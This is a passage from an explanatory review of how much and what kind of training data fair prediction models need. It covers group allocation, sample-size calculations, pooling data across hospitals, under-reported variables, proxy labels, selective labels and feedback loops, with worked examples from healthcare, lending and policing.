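The researchers then tried using a small sample to plan a larger one. The pilot sample contained 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books. They trained models on parts of it, fitted the scaling law to the results, and calculated which mix would give the lowest error in the worse-served genre. They then drew a new training set of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix, and repeated the procedure ten times.

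On average, the calculated mix gave a lower error in the worse-served genre than either equal numbers or the population shares, without raising the average error. But the recommendations varied enormously from one pilot sample to another. For a new set of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%, when the best share in hindsight was 7%. Rolf and colleagues advise caution, especially if the new sample will be much larger than the pilot. The hospital should be even more cautious, because it has fewer than half as many records from group B as the pilot had from each genre.

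A planner can avoid forecasting so far ahead by estimating only the direction in which to change the group sizes. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compares two ways to do this on a version of the waterbird task. The first adapts the scaling-law approach by adding 10% more data to each of four groups in turn and retraining the model each time. The second calculates the direction from a formula, with no extra training. The formula gave higher accuracy both on average and in the worst group, and the direction it produced was not always towards more equal group sizes.

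### When some records cost more than others

Records from group B may be expensive if, for example, the hospital has to hire interpreters or send staff to distant clinics. In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) consider how to divide a fixed budget among groups. The developer specifies the cost of a record from each group, a curve relating each group's performance to the data, and a weight for how much that group's performance matters. The best allocation maximizes the weighted sum of the groups' performances within the budget.

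Their illustration is a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of four countries. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 2 to label in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. A country's performance is the square root of its useful images. An image from another country counts as 0.3 of a useful image, and a country's own image counts as 1, except in country 2, where it counts as only 0.5. The results are:

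| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Buying 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the other two gives the highest average. Country 2 still does better than it would with equal numbers from each country, because it benefits from the larger total. Country 3 does worse, and it differs from countries 1 and 4 only in that its images are more expensive. If a group costs more to reach because society has served it badly, a developer who maximises the average will neglect it again unless they give it a higher weight. Cai and colleagues allow for such weights, and in their example, raising country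 4's weight to 1.5 moves 357 images from country 1 to country 4.

Penalising inequality directly can favour an outcome that is worse for every group. With a large enough penalty, performances of 1, 1 and 1 for three groups would score higher than 2, 3 and 4. Scoring by the sum of the logarithms of the performances avoids this problem while still favouring the worst-off groups.

Suppose a record from group B costs the hospital four times as much as one from group A. With p = 1, equal constants and a model that depends mainly on each group's own records, the best number of records from group B is 9,000 × √(0.3 / (4 × 0.7)), or about 2,950. The hospital should still spend its money on group B first, but only until it has collected about 1,950 more records, instead of the 4,900 it would collect if records from both groups cost the same.

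Developers seldom know the curves in advance, so Cai and colleagues propose an adaptive method. The developer buys records in small batches. After each batch, the developer retrains the model, estimates how much another batch from each group would add to the weighted sum per unit of money, and buys next from the group with the highest estimate. Cai and colleagues prove that this finds the best allocation if the estimates are right, returns diminish, and records from one group do not change the value of records from another, as when each group has its own model. Each batch from a group is then worth less than the one before, so buying the most valuable batch at each step yields the most valuable set. In numerical tests, the method also came close to the best allocation when records from one group did benefit others.

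A more obvious policy than the adaptive method is to keep sampling the group with the worst performance. Cai and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of polygenic risk scores, which predict disease from many genetic variants. They simulated 200,000 people of European and 200,000 of African ancestry and gave each group its own model. Increasing the training data from 500 to 5,000 pairs of ill and healthy people raised their measure of health benefit from 0.16 to 0.45 for European ancestry and from 1.69 to 2.31 for African ancestry. The policy of sampling the worst-off group therefore collected all its new data from people of European ancestry, whose model improved very little with the last records. The adaptive method did nearly as well as possible for a wide range of weights. The advantage for African ancestry came from the simulation's settings, whereas real scores tend to work worse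 for people of African descent, who make up about 2% of participants in the genetic studies behind them.

### Sample sizes for medical models

Medical statisticians usually start by deciding how good a model has to be, then calculate how many records it needs. By a traditional rule, a model needs at least ten people with the outcome for each predictor. About 100 people in group B's records fell ill, which would be enough under that rule for a separate model with ten predictors. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, review studies that recommend anywhere from five to 20 people with the outcome per predictor, and object that such rules ignore how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome.

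The figure of 511 patients for the kidney-injury model comes from formulas developed by Riley and colleagues. The formulas use the outcome's frequency, the number of predictors and the model's expected accuracy to calculate how many patients are needed to estimate the overall risk precisely and keep overfitting low. Overfitting occurs when a model fits chance patterns in the training data. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) found that the overfitting formula gives too small a sample size when a model separates high-risk from low-risk patients well.

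Such targets concern the patients as a whole. As the kidney model showed, a sample that meets them can leave very wide intervals around the risks of a small group. The newer method that Riley and colleagues used to calculate those intervals starts from the variance of one patient's predicted log-odds:

variance = (1/n) × x I⁻¹ xᵀ.

Here x is the patient's predictor values and I is the unit Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much information an average record provides about the model's parameters. Because the sample size n is a separate factor, planners can calculate I once and then try any value of n. x I⁻¹ xᵀ is large for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, including membership of a scarce group. To calculate it, planners have to assume a rough version of the model and know how the predictors are distributed, usually from a pilot study or an earlier dataset.

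A model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes shows how much the required sample size depends on the decision doctors have to make. The model has three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. The standard formulas give a sample size of 453 patients. With that many, the 95% intervals for predicted risk would average 8 percentage points wide, but the interval for one combination of predictors, found in only 1.2% of patients, would run from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 points or less would take 9,126 patients.

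Doctors might not need that precision. If they start preventive treatment at a risk of 6%, they will treat everyone with the rare combination whether the true risk is 28% or 70%, and Riley and colleagues consider a sample of 453 patients adequate. If the threshold were 20%, patients with a risk of 13% would be difficult to classify, and a sample of about 1,224 would be enough to classify most people reliably. Riley and colleagues have since extended the method to outcomes recorded as the time until an event.

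### A calculation for group B

Suppose one in ten patients in group B has a certain symptom and 20% of those with the symptom will fall ill. If the model estimates this risk from these patients alone, the formula reduces to

variance of the log-odds = 1 / (m × p × (1 − p)),

where m is the number of such patients in the records and p is now their risk. The hospital has about 100 of them, so the variance is 1/(100 × 0.16) = 0.0625 and the standard error is 0.25. A 20% risk has log-odds of −1.39. The 95% interval runs from −1.88 to −0.90, which corresponds to risks from 13% to 29%.

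If doctors act at a threshold of 10%, the whole interval is above it and the hospital probably has enough records for this decision. If they act at 15%, which has log-odds of −1.73, the interval includes the threshold. To bring its lower end up to 15%, 1.96 standard errors must fit into the distance of 0.348 between the two log-odds. The standard error can then be at most 0.178, so

m = 1 / (0.16 × 0.178²) ≈ 198.

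Because only one in ten patients in group B has the symptom, the hospital needs 1,980 records from the group, or 980 more than it has. If it kept collecting records in the old 90:10 mix, it would have to add 9,800 to get those 980. If it could look only for group B patients with the symptom, it would need only 98 more records.

The calculation assumes that the estimate will be exactly 20%. In about half of samples it will be lower, and the interval will still include 15%. Shamsutdinova and colleagues distinguish sample sizes that meet a target on average from those that meet it with high probability, which statisticians call assurance. For an 80% chance that the interval lies entirely above 15%, the distance of 0.348 must equal about 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. The hospital then needs 404 patients with the symptom, or about 3,000 more records from group B.

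Real models seldom reduce to such a simple formula, so *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation, which works for any type of model. The planner assumes a plausible true model and simulates a population of at least 100,000 people. The planner then draws a training set of the proposed size, trains a model on it, and measures how far its performance falls short of the true model's. Repeating this about 1,000 times gives the average shortfall and the probability of meeting a target. Because the simulated population includes characteristics such as ethnicity, the planner can check every measure within each group. The results depend on how realistic the assumed true model is, so Riley and colleagues recommend trying several.

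Shamsutdinova and colleagues offer a similar program, pmsims, which saves time by simulating a limited number of sample sizes and estimating the curve between them. It aims for assurance by default, but they list fairness measures as future work.

The hospital also needs records for testing, which these calculations do not include. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) gives a formula for one aspect of calibration, the ratio of observed to predicted cases. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √((1 − φ)/(Nφ)), where φ is the base rate and N is the number of test patients. With 100 test patients from group B and a base rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.3, so a ratio of 1 would have a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.80. Estimating the ratio to within about 20% would take 1,040 test patients from group B.

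### Is another record worth its cost?

A narrower interval is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. Safari, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2024), in *Expected value of sample information calculations for risk prediction model development*, measure the value of new records by their effect on net benefit, which for a threshold t is

(fraction of people who are true positives) − t/(1 − t) × (fraction who are false positives).

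The expected value of sample information is the expected gain from a given number of new records. To estimate it, an analyst can resample the existing data many times and treat the model trained on each resample as the true model. The analyst then uses that model to generate new patients and outcomes, retrains the original model on the old and new records together, and calculates how much its net benefit improves. The expected gain cannot exceed the gain from knowing the true model.

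Their example predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, starting from 1,000 patients and using a threshold of 1%. With about 800,000 heart attacks a year in the United States, the expected gains are:

| New records | Extra true positives a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39 |
| 16,000 | 82 |
| Perfect knowledge | 89 |

The first 1,000 records add one true positive a year for every 26 records, while the next 15,000 add one for every 350. A true positive here is a patient who will die and whom the model correctly flags, so it is not necessarily a life saved. At $100 a record, the first batch would cost $100,000 and the second $1.5 million, for similar gains. The recommended sample size under the standard formulas is 2,013 patients, but more records beyond that would still add a good deal.

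Safari and colleagues do not divide the value between groups. A hospital could do so by multiplying each group's gain per patient by its number of patients. If the gain per patient were the same, records that help group A would appear more than twice as valuable as records that help group B, because group A has more patients. But group B has few records, so its next 1,000 are likely to improve predictions for each of its patients far more than another 1,000 would for group A.

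## When does more data fail to help?

The calculations in the previous section assume that the hospital's new records are a random sample of its own group B patients. They also assume that group B's records contain something the model can't learn from group A's, and that staff record every variable and outcome correctly. When one of these assumptions fails, the hospital can pay for thousands of records and gain little or end up with a worse model.

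### Records from somewhere else

Suppose the hospital cannot wait for more patients of its own, so it takes group B records from a hospital in another city. In the earlier example, 100 of its own group B patients had a certain symptom and a 20% risk. An estimate from those 100 patients has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The other hospital can supply 400 such patients, but their risk is 28%, perhaps because doctors there send milder cases elsewhere. Pooling the two sets gives, on average,

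(100 × 20% + 400 × 28%) / 500 = 26.4%.

The standard error halves to 2 points, but the estimate is now 6.4 points too high. The typical error (the root mean square, which combines the two) rises from 4.0 to 6.7 points, and adding more records from the other city would push it towards 8. Borrowing these 400 records would reduce the typical error only if the other city's risk were within about 4.5 points of 20%.

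A developer who has used up one source can get more records only by adding sources whose patients differ. The benefit of a larger sample can then be offset by harm from distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the people the model will serve. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) named this problem in *The Data Addition Dilemma* and studied it at the 12 largest hospitals in eICU, a database of American intensive-care patients, using models that predict death. Adding hospital 443's records to hospital 243's raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08, but adding the same records to hospital 420's lowered the AUC there by 0.01.

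Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race and mortality did not predict which hospitals' data would help when added. A classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart was a somewhat better guide. The more easily it could distinguish them, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to perform at the other. The correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation, but it was still useful in the cases examined. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

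The effect on the worst-served group was much harder to predict. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised that group's accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 and lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop. Hospital 199's patients are 96% White, and a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients.

Chest X-rays show a similar pattern. *When More is Less* (2023) reports that adding a second hospital's dataset reduced the worst group's accuracy in 43% of cases, even though the model was then tested on data from that hospital. It suggests that pooling creates misleading clues. If an illness is more common at one hospital, and that hospital's images have a recognisable look, a model can learn to treat the look as a sign of the illness.

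### Choosing sources with many patients from the group

One obvious response is to add data from sources with many patients from the under-sampled group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this on the same 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 records from one hospital, then added 1,000 more from either the same hospital or another one. In other runs, they added only the patients from one ethnic group.

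With logistic regression, the change in accuracy for a group was not significantly related to the number of its records added or the rise in its share of the data. The similarity between the group's patients at the two hospitals did not predict the change either. With an LSTM, a neural network for sequential data, all three measures predicted gains for Black patients but not for the other groups.

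The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Patients | Recalibrated | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| White | No | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| Other | No | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |

Without recalibration, results for Black patients varied by about eight points depending on the source, and the median source barely helped them. Some of that range is probably due to chance, because some of the groups are very small. At hospital 338, for example, only 41 of 2,762 patients were Black. For the same reason, the lack of a significant relationship does not prove that patient numbers are irrelevant, but a developer cannot rely on them when choosing among other hospitals' records.

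Tan and colleagues think a better guide is what they call mean discrepancy:

mean discrepancy = |fraction of the group that the model flags − fraction of the group that has the outcome|.

If ten of 100 patients die and the model flags four, the discrepancy is 0.06. At least six of the model's decisions must then be wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 94%. This limit partly explains why minority groups in the eICU data tended to gain accuracy when an added source reduced their discrepancy. But a low discrepancy does not guarantee high accuracy. If the model instead flagged ten patients who all survived, the discrepancy would be zero, but accuracy would be 80% because the model would also have missed the ten who died.

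The proposed rule is to add the data source that most reduces the group's discrepancy. To apply it, a developer has to retrain the model with each source and test it on patients from the group whose outcomes are known. The developer could then measure the group's accuracy directly, so the rule is more useful for explaining past results than for saving work.

### What recalibration adds

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's predicted risks to match observed frequencies. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from predicted to observed risk, so it does not reverse the order of any two patients by risk. They fitted it on 200 records held back from the same mix of hospitals as the training data.

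This improved the results for White patients with the best, median and worst sources. For Black patients, it raised the median gain from 0.6 to 1.5 points but worsened both the best and the worst results. Tan and colleagues write that combining new data with recalibration improves the worst cases on average, but their figures show this only for White patients. A likely reason is that 200 records are too few. At a hospital where a tenth of patients are Black, they would include about 20 Black patients, of whom one or two would have died, so the curve is fitted mostly to the majority.

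They also conclude that choosing the right source matters more than recalibrating, because the best source without recalibration usually beat the worst source with it. That comparison is biased towards choosing a source, because developers seldom know in advance which one is best, whereas anyone with some held-out records can recalibrate.

### Groups that do not need their own records

A group's own records have no special value when what a model learns from other people applies equally well to the group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues propose a way to recognise such cases. A neural network converts each image or text into a list of numbers, called a representation, before making a prediction. Their separation hypothesis is that the more differently the network represents a group's members from other people with the same outcome, the more the model's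 accuracy for that group depends on the group's allocation.

They illustrate this with a small network that tells odd handwritten digits from even ones. Half of the digits were red and half green, and the network represented the two colours almost identically. It did about equally well on red digits whether or not fine-tuning, the later stage of training, included any. But it represented digits below five differently from larger ones, and its accuracy on either group fell sharply when fine-tuning left that group out.

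For two versions of a network that differ only in how much fine-tuning data came from each group, they prove that

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

Here ε is the separation between the groups, measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' representations fall in any given region, among people with the same outcome. It is 0 if the representations have the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. If ε is small, any rule based on the representations treats both groups almost alike, so each version's accuracy in the group is within ε of its overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 0.01, the group's accuracy can change by at most 0.05.

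This reasoning works if the groups have equal base rates, or if accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. If neither condition holds, a model that flags everyone and a model that flags nobody could have the same overall accuracy but very different accuracy in a group where nearly everyone is ill.

In the experiments, the total amount of fine-tuning data stayed fixed while one group's allocation rose from 0% to 100%. The gain in a group's balanced accuracy ranged from nothing to about 14 percentage points. Some averages over the two groups in each pair, when fine-tuning adjusted the whole network, were:

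| Task | How the data divide | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 points |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 points |
| | Men or women | 0.4 points |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 points |
| Malignant skin lesions, from photographs | Original dataset | 12.9 points |
| | Part of the body | 8.2 points |
| | Men or women | 5.8 points |
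| Toxic online comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 points |

Greater separation went with greater sensitivity to allocation. More familiar explanations did not hold consistently, since groups that were scarce in the original training data, or for which the original model performed poorly, did not reliably gain from a larger allocation. Results from one task also may not generalise to another. In the table, the mix of men and women hardly mattered for chest X-rays but mattered quite a lot for skin lesions.

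The researchers then tested the idea on two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Both models separated images more by view and type of scan than by sex or race. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or type of scan raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race barely changed it. A radiology department with a limited budget might therefore help its patients more by collecting the missing views than by balancing its data by sex or race.

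Changing the mix of groups in the training data can even harm the group it is supposed to help. In experiments by Borza and colleagues, more representative data often produced less fair models, and over-sampling an under-represented group sometimes increased the bias against it.

The separation is hard to measure for a small group because small samples make groups look further apart than they are. Broad categories also hide differences between the groups within them. A model may be insensitive to the mix of white and non-white patients and still need more records from one particular ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

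### Variables that are emptier for one group

Suppose half of the hospital's group B patients have been in hospital before. Those patients have a 30% risk of illness, and the others have a 10% risk. Half of the patients with earlier stays are recorded as having none, because they stayed at hospitals that do not share data. Of every 100 group B patients, 75 then have a zero in their records: 50 with a true risk of 10% and 25 with a true risk of 30%. If nothing else distinguishes them, the best prediction for all 75 is their average risk, 16.7%, however many such records the hospital collects.

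Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied this problem in government data. American agencies can often see the medical claims of people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, but not those of people with private insurance. A zero in the data may therefore mean that someone had no treatment or that the agency could not see the treatment they had. Most methods for missing data do not fit this case because they assume that missing values are left blank.

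The researchers trained a model on one county's birth records to predict whether child protective services would remove a newborn from the family within three years. They then set the parents' mental and behavioural health variables to zero for families not on Medicaid. When the model selected up to 10% of all families, this change made it select Medicaid families about 10% more often. The true effect may be larger, because the original data was already missing many records of private treatment. The programme that inspired the model offers selected families voluntary help, but using a similar score for investigations would expose poorer families to more scrutiny.

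More records from Medicaid families would not correct this, because the missing information is about families without Medicaid. Leaving out the health variables was not a reliable fix either. It reversed the disparity between families with and without Medicaid, and it increased the selection of Black families when the model selected fewer than about 7% of all families.

Akpinar and colleagues propose correcting the loss during training. If a fraction m of the true values appear in the records and the rest appear as zero, the corrected loss is

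(loss with the recorded value) / m − ((1 − m) / m) × (loss with a zero).

Averaged over which values go missing, this equals the loss with the true value. When the model makes a prediction, the researchers also replace each zero with the average true value among people whose records show a zero. In the hospital example, that average is 25/75, or one third of an earlier stay. On the COMPAS reoffending data, with simulated outcomes and artificially added gaps, the method considerably reduced disparities without a visible loss of accuracy.

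However, the developer has to know m. The researchers estimate m from the data by assuming that values go missing at random within each group, but an outside source, such as an insurer's claims, would be safer. A modest amount of such data could help the hospital more than thousands of extra records with the same gaps.

### Outcomes that stand in for something else

As with the emergency admissions earlier, more records cannot correct bias in the outcome itself. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra variables can make matters worse when the model predicts a proxy, such as arrests instead of offences. This contradicts the usual attitude, which the legal scholar Julian Nyarko describes in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) as the belief that giving a model all the available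 data can't hurt.

If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If people's behaviour tends to stay the same, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

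Their theorem generalizes this. Suppose that, among people who are alike on the other variables, an extra variable is associated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. If the variable enters the model linearly, leaving it out lowers the average squared error for the true outcome. But if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random error unrelated to the variables, adding information still helps.

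A developer usually cannot check the condition, because the true outcome is missing from the data. The researchers had real records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one American county, but they had to simulate who reoffended. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the predictions under some of their assumptions about the link between neighbourhood and crime, and worsened them under others.

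Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. Black patients tend to incur lower costs than equally sick White patients, partly because they have less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues ran a more direct test on a synthetic copy of patient records that included both costs and illness. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 variables and another from the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the model with fewer variables selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

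They most directly recommend collecting the true outcome, if only for some people, and don't conclude that developers should collect less data. Such a sample may be too small to train a model on, but developers could still use it to find which of several models predicts the true outcome best.

### The case for a fresh sample

People who favour collecting more data can reply that these studies do not test their recommendation. In the first example, 400 more of the hospital's own group B patients would reduce the standard error from 4.0 to 1.8 points without adding bias, while the 400 borrowed records increased the typical error to 6.7 points. Irene Chen, who co-wrote both studies of the 12 hospitals, also co-wrote the 2018 paper that recommended collecting more data to reduce variance. That recommendation is compatible with the two studies because it assumed new records from the same population.

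Tan and colleagues included a version of this comparison. Adding 1,000 records from the same hospital generally improved accuracy, both overall and within groups. However, it was not always the best choice, and at hospital 420 it sometimes reduced accuracy for smaller groups. The added records had the hospital's usual mix of patients, though, so they included few people from any small group.

The separation experiments have a similar limitation. They kept the total number of records fixed, so each record added for one group replaced a record from the other. If accuracy does not change, the two kinds of record are interchangeable, but increasing the total could still help.

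Developers cannot always collect a new sample. Tan and colleagues assume that developers have usually exhausted the data from their own population, and a hospital with few group B patients may wait years for another 1,000. If the new patients pass through the same record system, their data will have the same missing variables and unreliable outcomes.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a test to help determine, before more data are collected, whether a group needs more records or a different outcome for the model to predict. Using less than 10% of the training data, the test trains a network to compress and reconstruct each group's records, then estimates from the learning curve how many records the group needs. Among patients with high predicted costs, the estimates for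 Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4, which suggests that cost meant different things in the two groups. When the researchers used the number of active chronic conditions instead of costs, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

For chest X-rays, the test result favoured collecting more data, and doing so reduced the gaps in AUC by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. This is the most encouraging result for collection among these studies, but the extra records came from existing public datasets, whereas the hospital would have to find and recruit its patients.

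## What if people are missing from the data because of past decisions about them?

A lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes. If it lends to more people from an under-sampled group but keeps choosing borrowers in the same way, it still won't learn whether the people it turns down would have repaid. Similarly, a court finds out whether a defendant would offend again before trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are known. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in hospitals, where only patients whom doctors chose to test have a confirmed diagnosis.

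### When weighting works and when it fails

Suppose 1,000 people from group B apply for a loan. Half have a long credit record and a 10% risk of default, and half have a short record and a 30% risk, so 200 of them would default if they all got loans. The lender accepts 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, and within each half its choice has nothing to do with risk. As with the UK Biobank volunteers, each person's weight is 1 divided by the chance of being included:

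| | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults | Weight | Weighted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Short record | 500 | 100 | 30 | 5 | 150 |

The default rate appears to be 14% (70 in 500) without weights, but weighting gives the correct rate of 20% (200 in 1,000). A model that uses the length of the record as a predictor would get the individual risks right without weights, but the lender would still need weights to calculate averages over all applicants, such as an error rate.

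Now suppose a loan officer asks applicants about their jobs but does not write down the answers. Half of the people with short records have a steady job and a 10% risk of default, and the other half have a 50% risk. The officer again accepts 100 of them, all with steady jobs, and only ten default. The weighted total of defaults is 50 + 5 × 10 = 100, so the default rate appears to be 10%, half the true figure. No weights based on the records can correct this, because the records don't show who has a steady job.

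Weighting also fails if the lender rejects everyone with a short record, because no accepted applicant can stand in for them. Anywhere from none to all 500 of them might have defaulted, so the overall default rate could be anything from 5% to 55%. A model can extrapolate from people with long records, but the lender can't check the result.

Outcomes are "missing at random" if acceptance depends only on recorded variables, and there is "overlap" if everyone has some chance of acceptance. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions to work out exactly how accurate and fair a model could be. If judges may have known more than the records contain, the paper gives only a range, and only for certain measures of error.

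### Unfairness that remains after a correction

Selective labels can also mislead a developer who adjusts a model to be fair. Suppose a lender has two groups of applicants, each with 100 creditworthy people, half with high scores and half with middling ones. In the past, the lender accepted all 100 in group A, but in group B it accepted the 50 with high scores and only ten of the others, more or less at random. It now wants equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 90% in both groups.

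In group A, the lender approves 90% of creditworthy applicants by accepting everyone with a high score and the top 80% of those with middling scores. In group B, it has repayment records for only 60 of the 100 creditworthy applicants. Accepting everyone with a high score and the top 40% of those with middling scores would approve 54 of those 60, which is also 90%, but only 70 of the full 100. The lender therefore thinks the two groups' approval rates are equal when they are 90% and 70%.

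Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call this residual unfairness. They prove that it harms the group that past decisions treated more harshly, provided the screening distorted that group's scores in the way the example shows. (Blum and Stangl's theorem on missing positives avoids the problem because its positives disappear at random, whatever their risk.)

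They also looked for the effect in records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police searched people in the street. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether someone suspected of carrying a weapon was innocent, then adjusted it so that police would wrongly target the same share of innocent people in every racial group. The shares were equal among people whom officers had stopped. When Kallus and Zhou reweighted the stops to match the race and precinct of the city's residents, the shares were no longer equal:

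| Innocent people wrongly targeted | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Every group, among people stopped | 11% | 14% |
| White residents | 11% | 15% |
| Black residents | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic residents | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic residents | 20% | 22% |
| Other residents | 16% | 17% |

These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resemble the people they did not stop. That is hard to believe when the variables include the officers' reasons for suspicion, so the table is better as an illustration than as a measurement. A lender could make more reliable estimates because, unlike police, who have no file on people they never stopped, it usually keeps the applications it rejects and can use them to estimate how likely each kind of applicant was to be accepted.

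*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to compare groups using only accepted people, and considers predicting everyone else's outcomes. But those predictions come from a model trained on accepted people, so they can have the same flaw.

### Feedback loops

The distortion can grow when developers retrain a model on the results of its own decisions. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this with a simple model of a police force with one officer and two areas to patrol. An urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is the force's running estimate of where crime happens.

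Suppose a visit to area A has a 10% chance of discovering a crime and a visit to area B has an 11% chance. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each area, about 11/21, or 52.4%, of the first new balls will be for B. Once B has 52.4% of all the balls, it gets about 54.8% of the new ones, because the officer now visits B more often and is still slightly more likely to discover a crime on each visit. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run every patrol goes to B. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls the urn started with, so the force never learns that the rates are equal.

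They then simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug use. The first area should have received about 57% of the patrols, but under the urn model it received all of them. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is a form of weighting. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the force discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With this correction, the urn model settled near the correct split. PredPol, a commercial program that some American police departments used, did too, but with more fluctuation. The correction works because the force sets the patrol probabilities and both areas always have some chance of a visit. It also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data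 are skewed by area and type of crime.

A similar loop can occur in lending. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a lender's first model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom repay. Retraining on those people alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because the data contain no defaults.

### Thin credit files

In American credit scoring, past lending decisions can leave a group with worse data even when it has plenty of records. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit reports of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property and marketing records. They inferred who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority from names and addresses, because credit reports do not record race and the law limits when lenders may record it. To get around selective labels, they checked whether mortgage applicants,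 including rejected ones, fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years.

VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. To explain these gaps, Blattner and Nelson considered whether the scoring model mainly fits patterns in the majority's data, or whether these groups' credit files contain less information.

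To test the first, they trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. Neither training a separate model for each group nor weighting the data so that the groups counted equally changed the gap much. The training data included more than 80,000 minority applicants, so a shortage of records is not a likely cause either.

Minority applicants were about twice as likely as other applicants to have only ever had one or two accounts. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with that few accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to 14. Minority applicants were also more likely to have a serious past default, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine categories by the thickness of their files, their past defaults and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in how many applicants from each group fell into each category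 accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 difference in AUC between minority and other applicants, or 46%, and for 53% of the difference for low-income applicants.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted, and adding data on payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict. If so, longer credit files would not reduce this part of the gap much.

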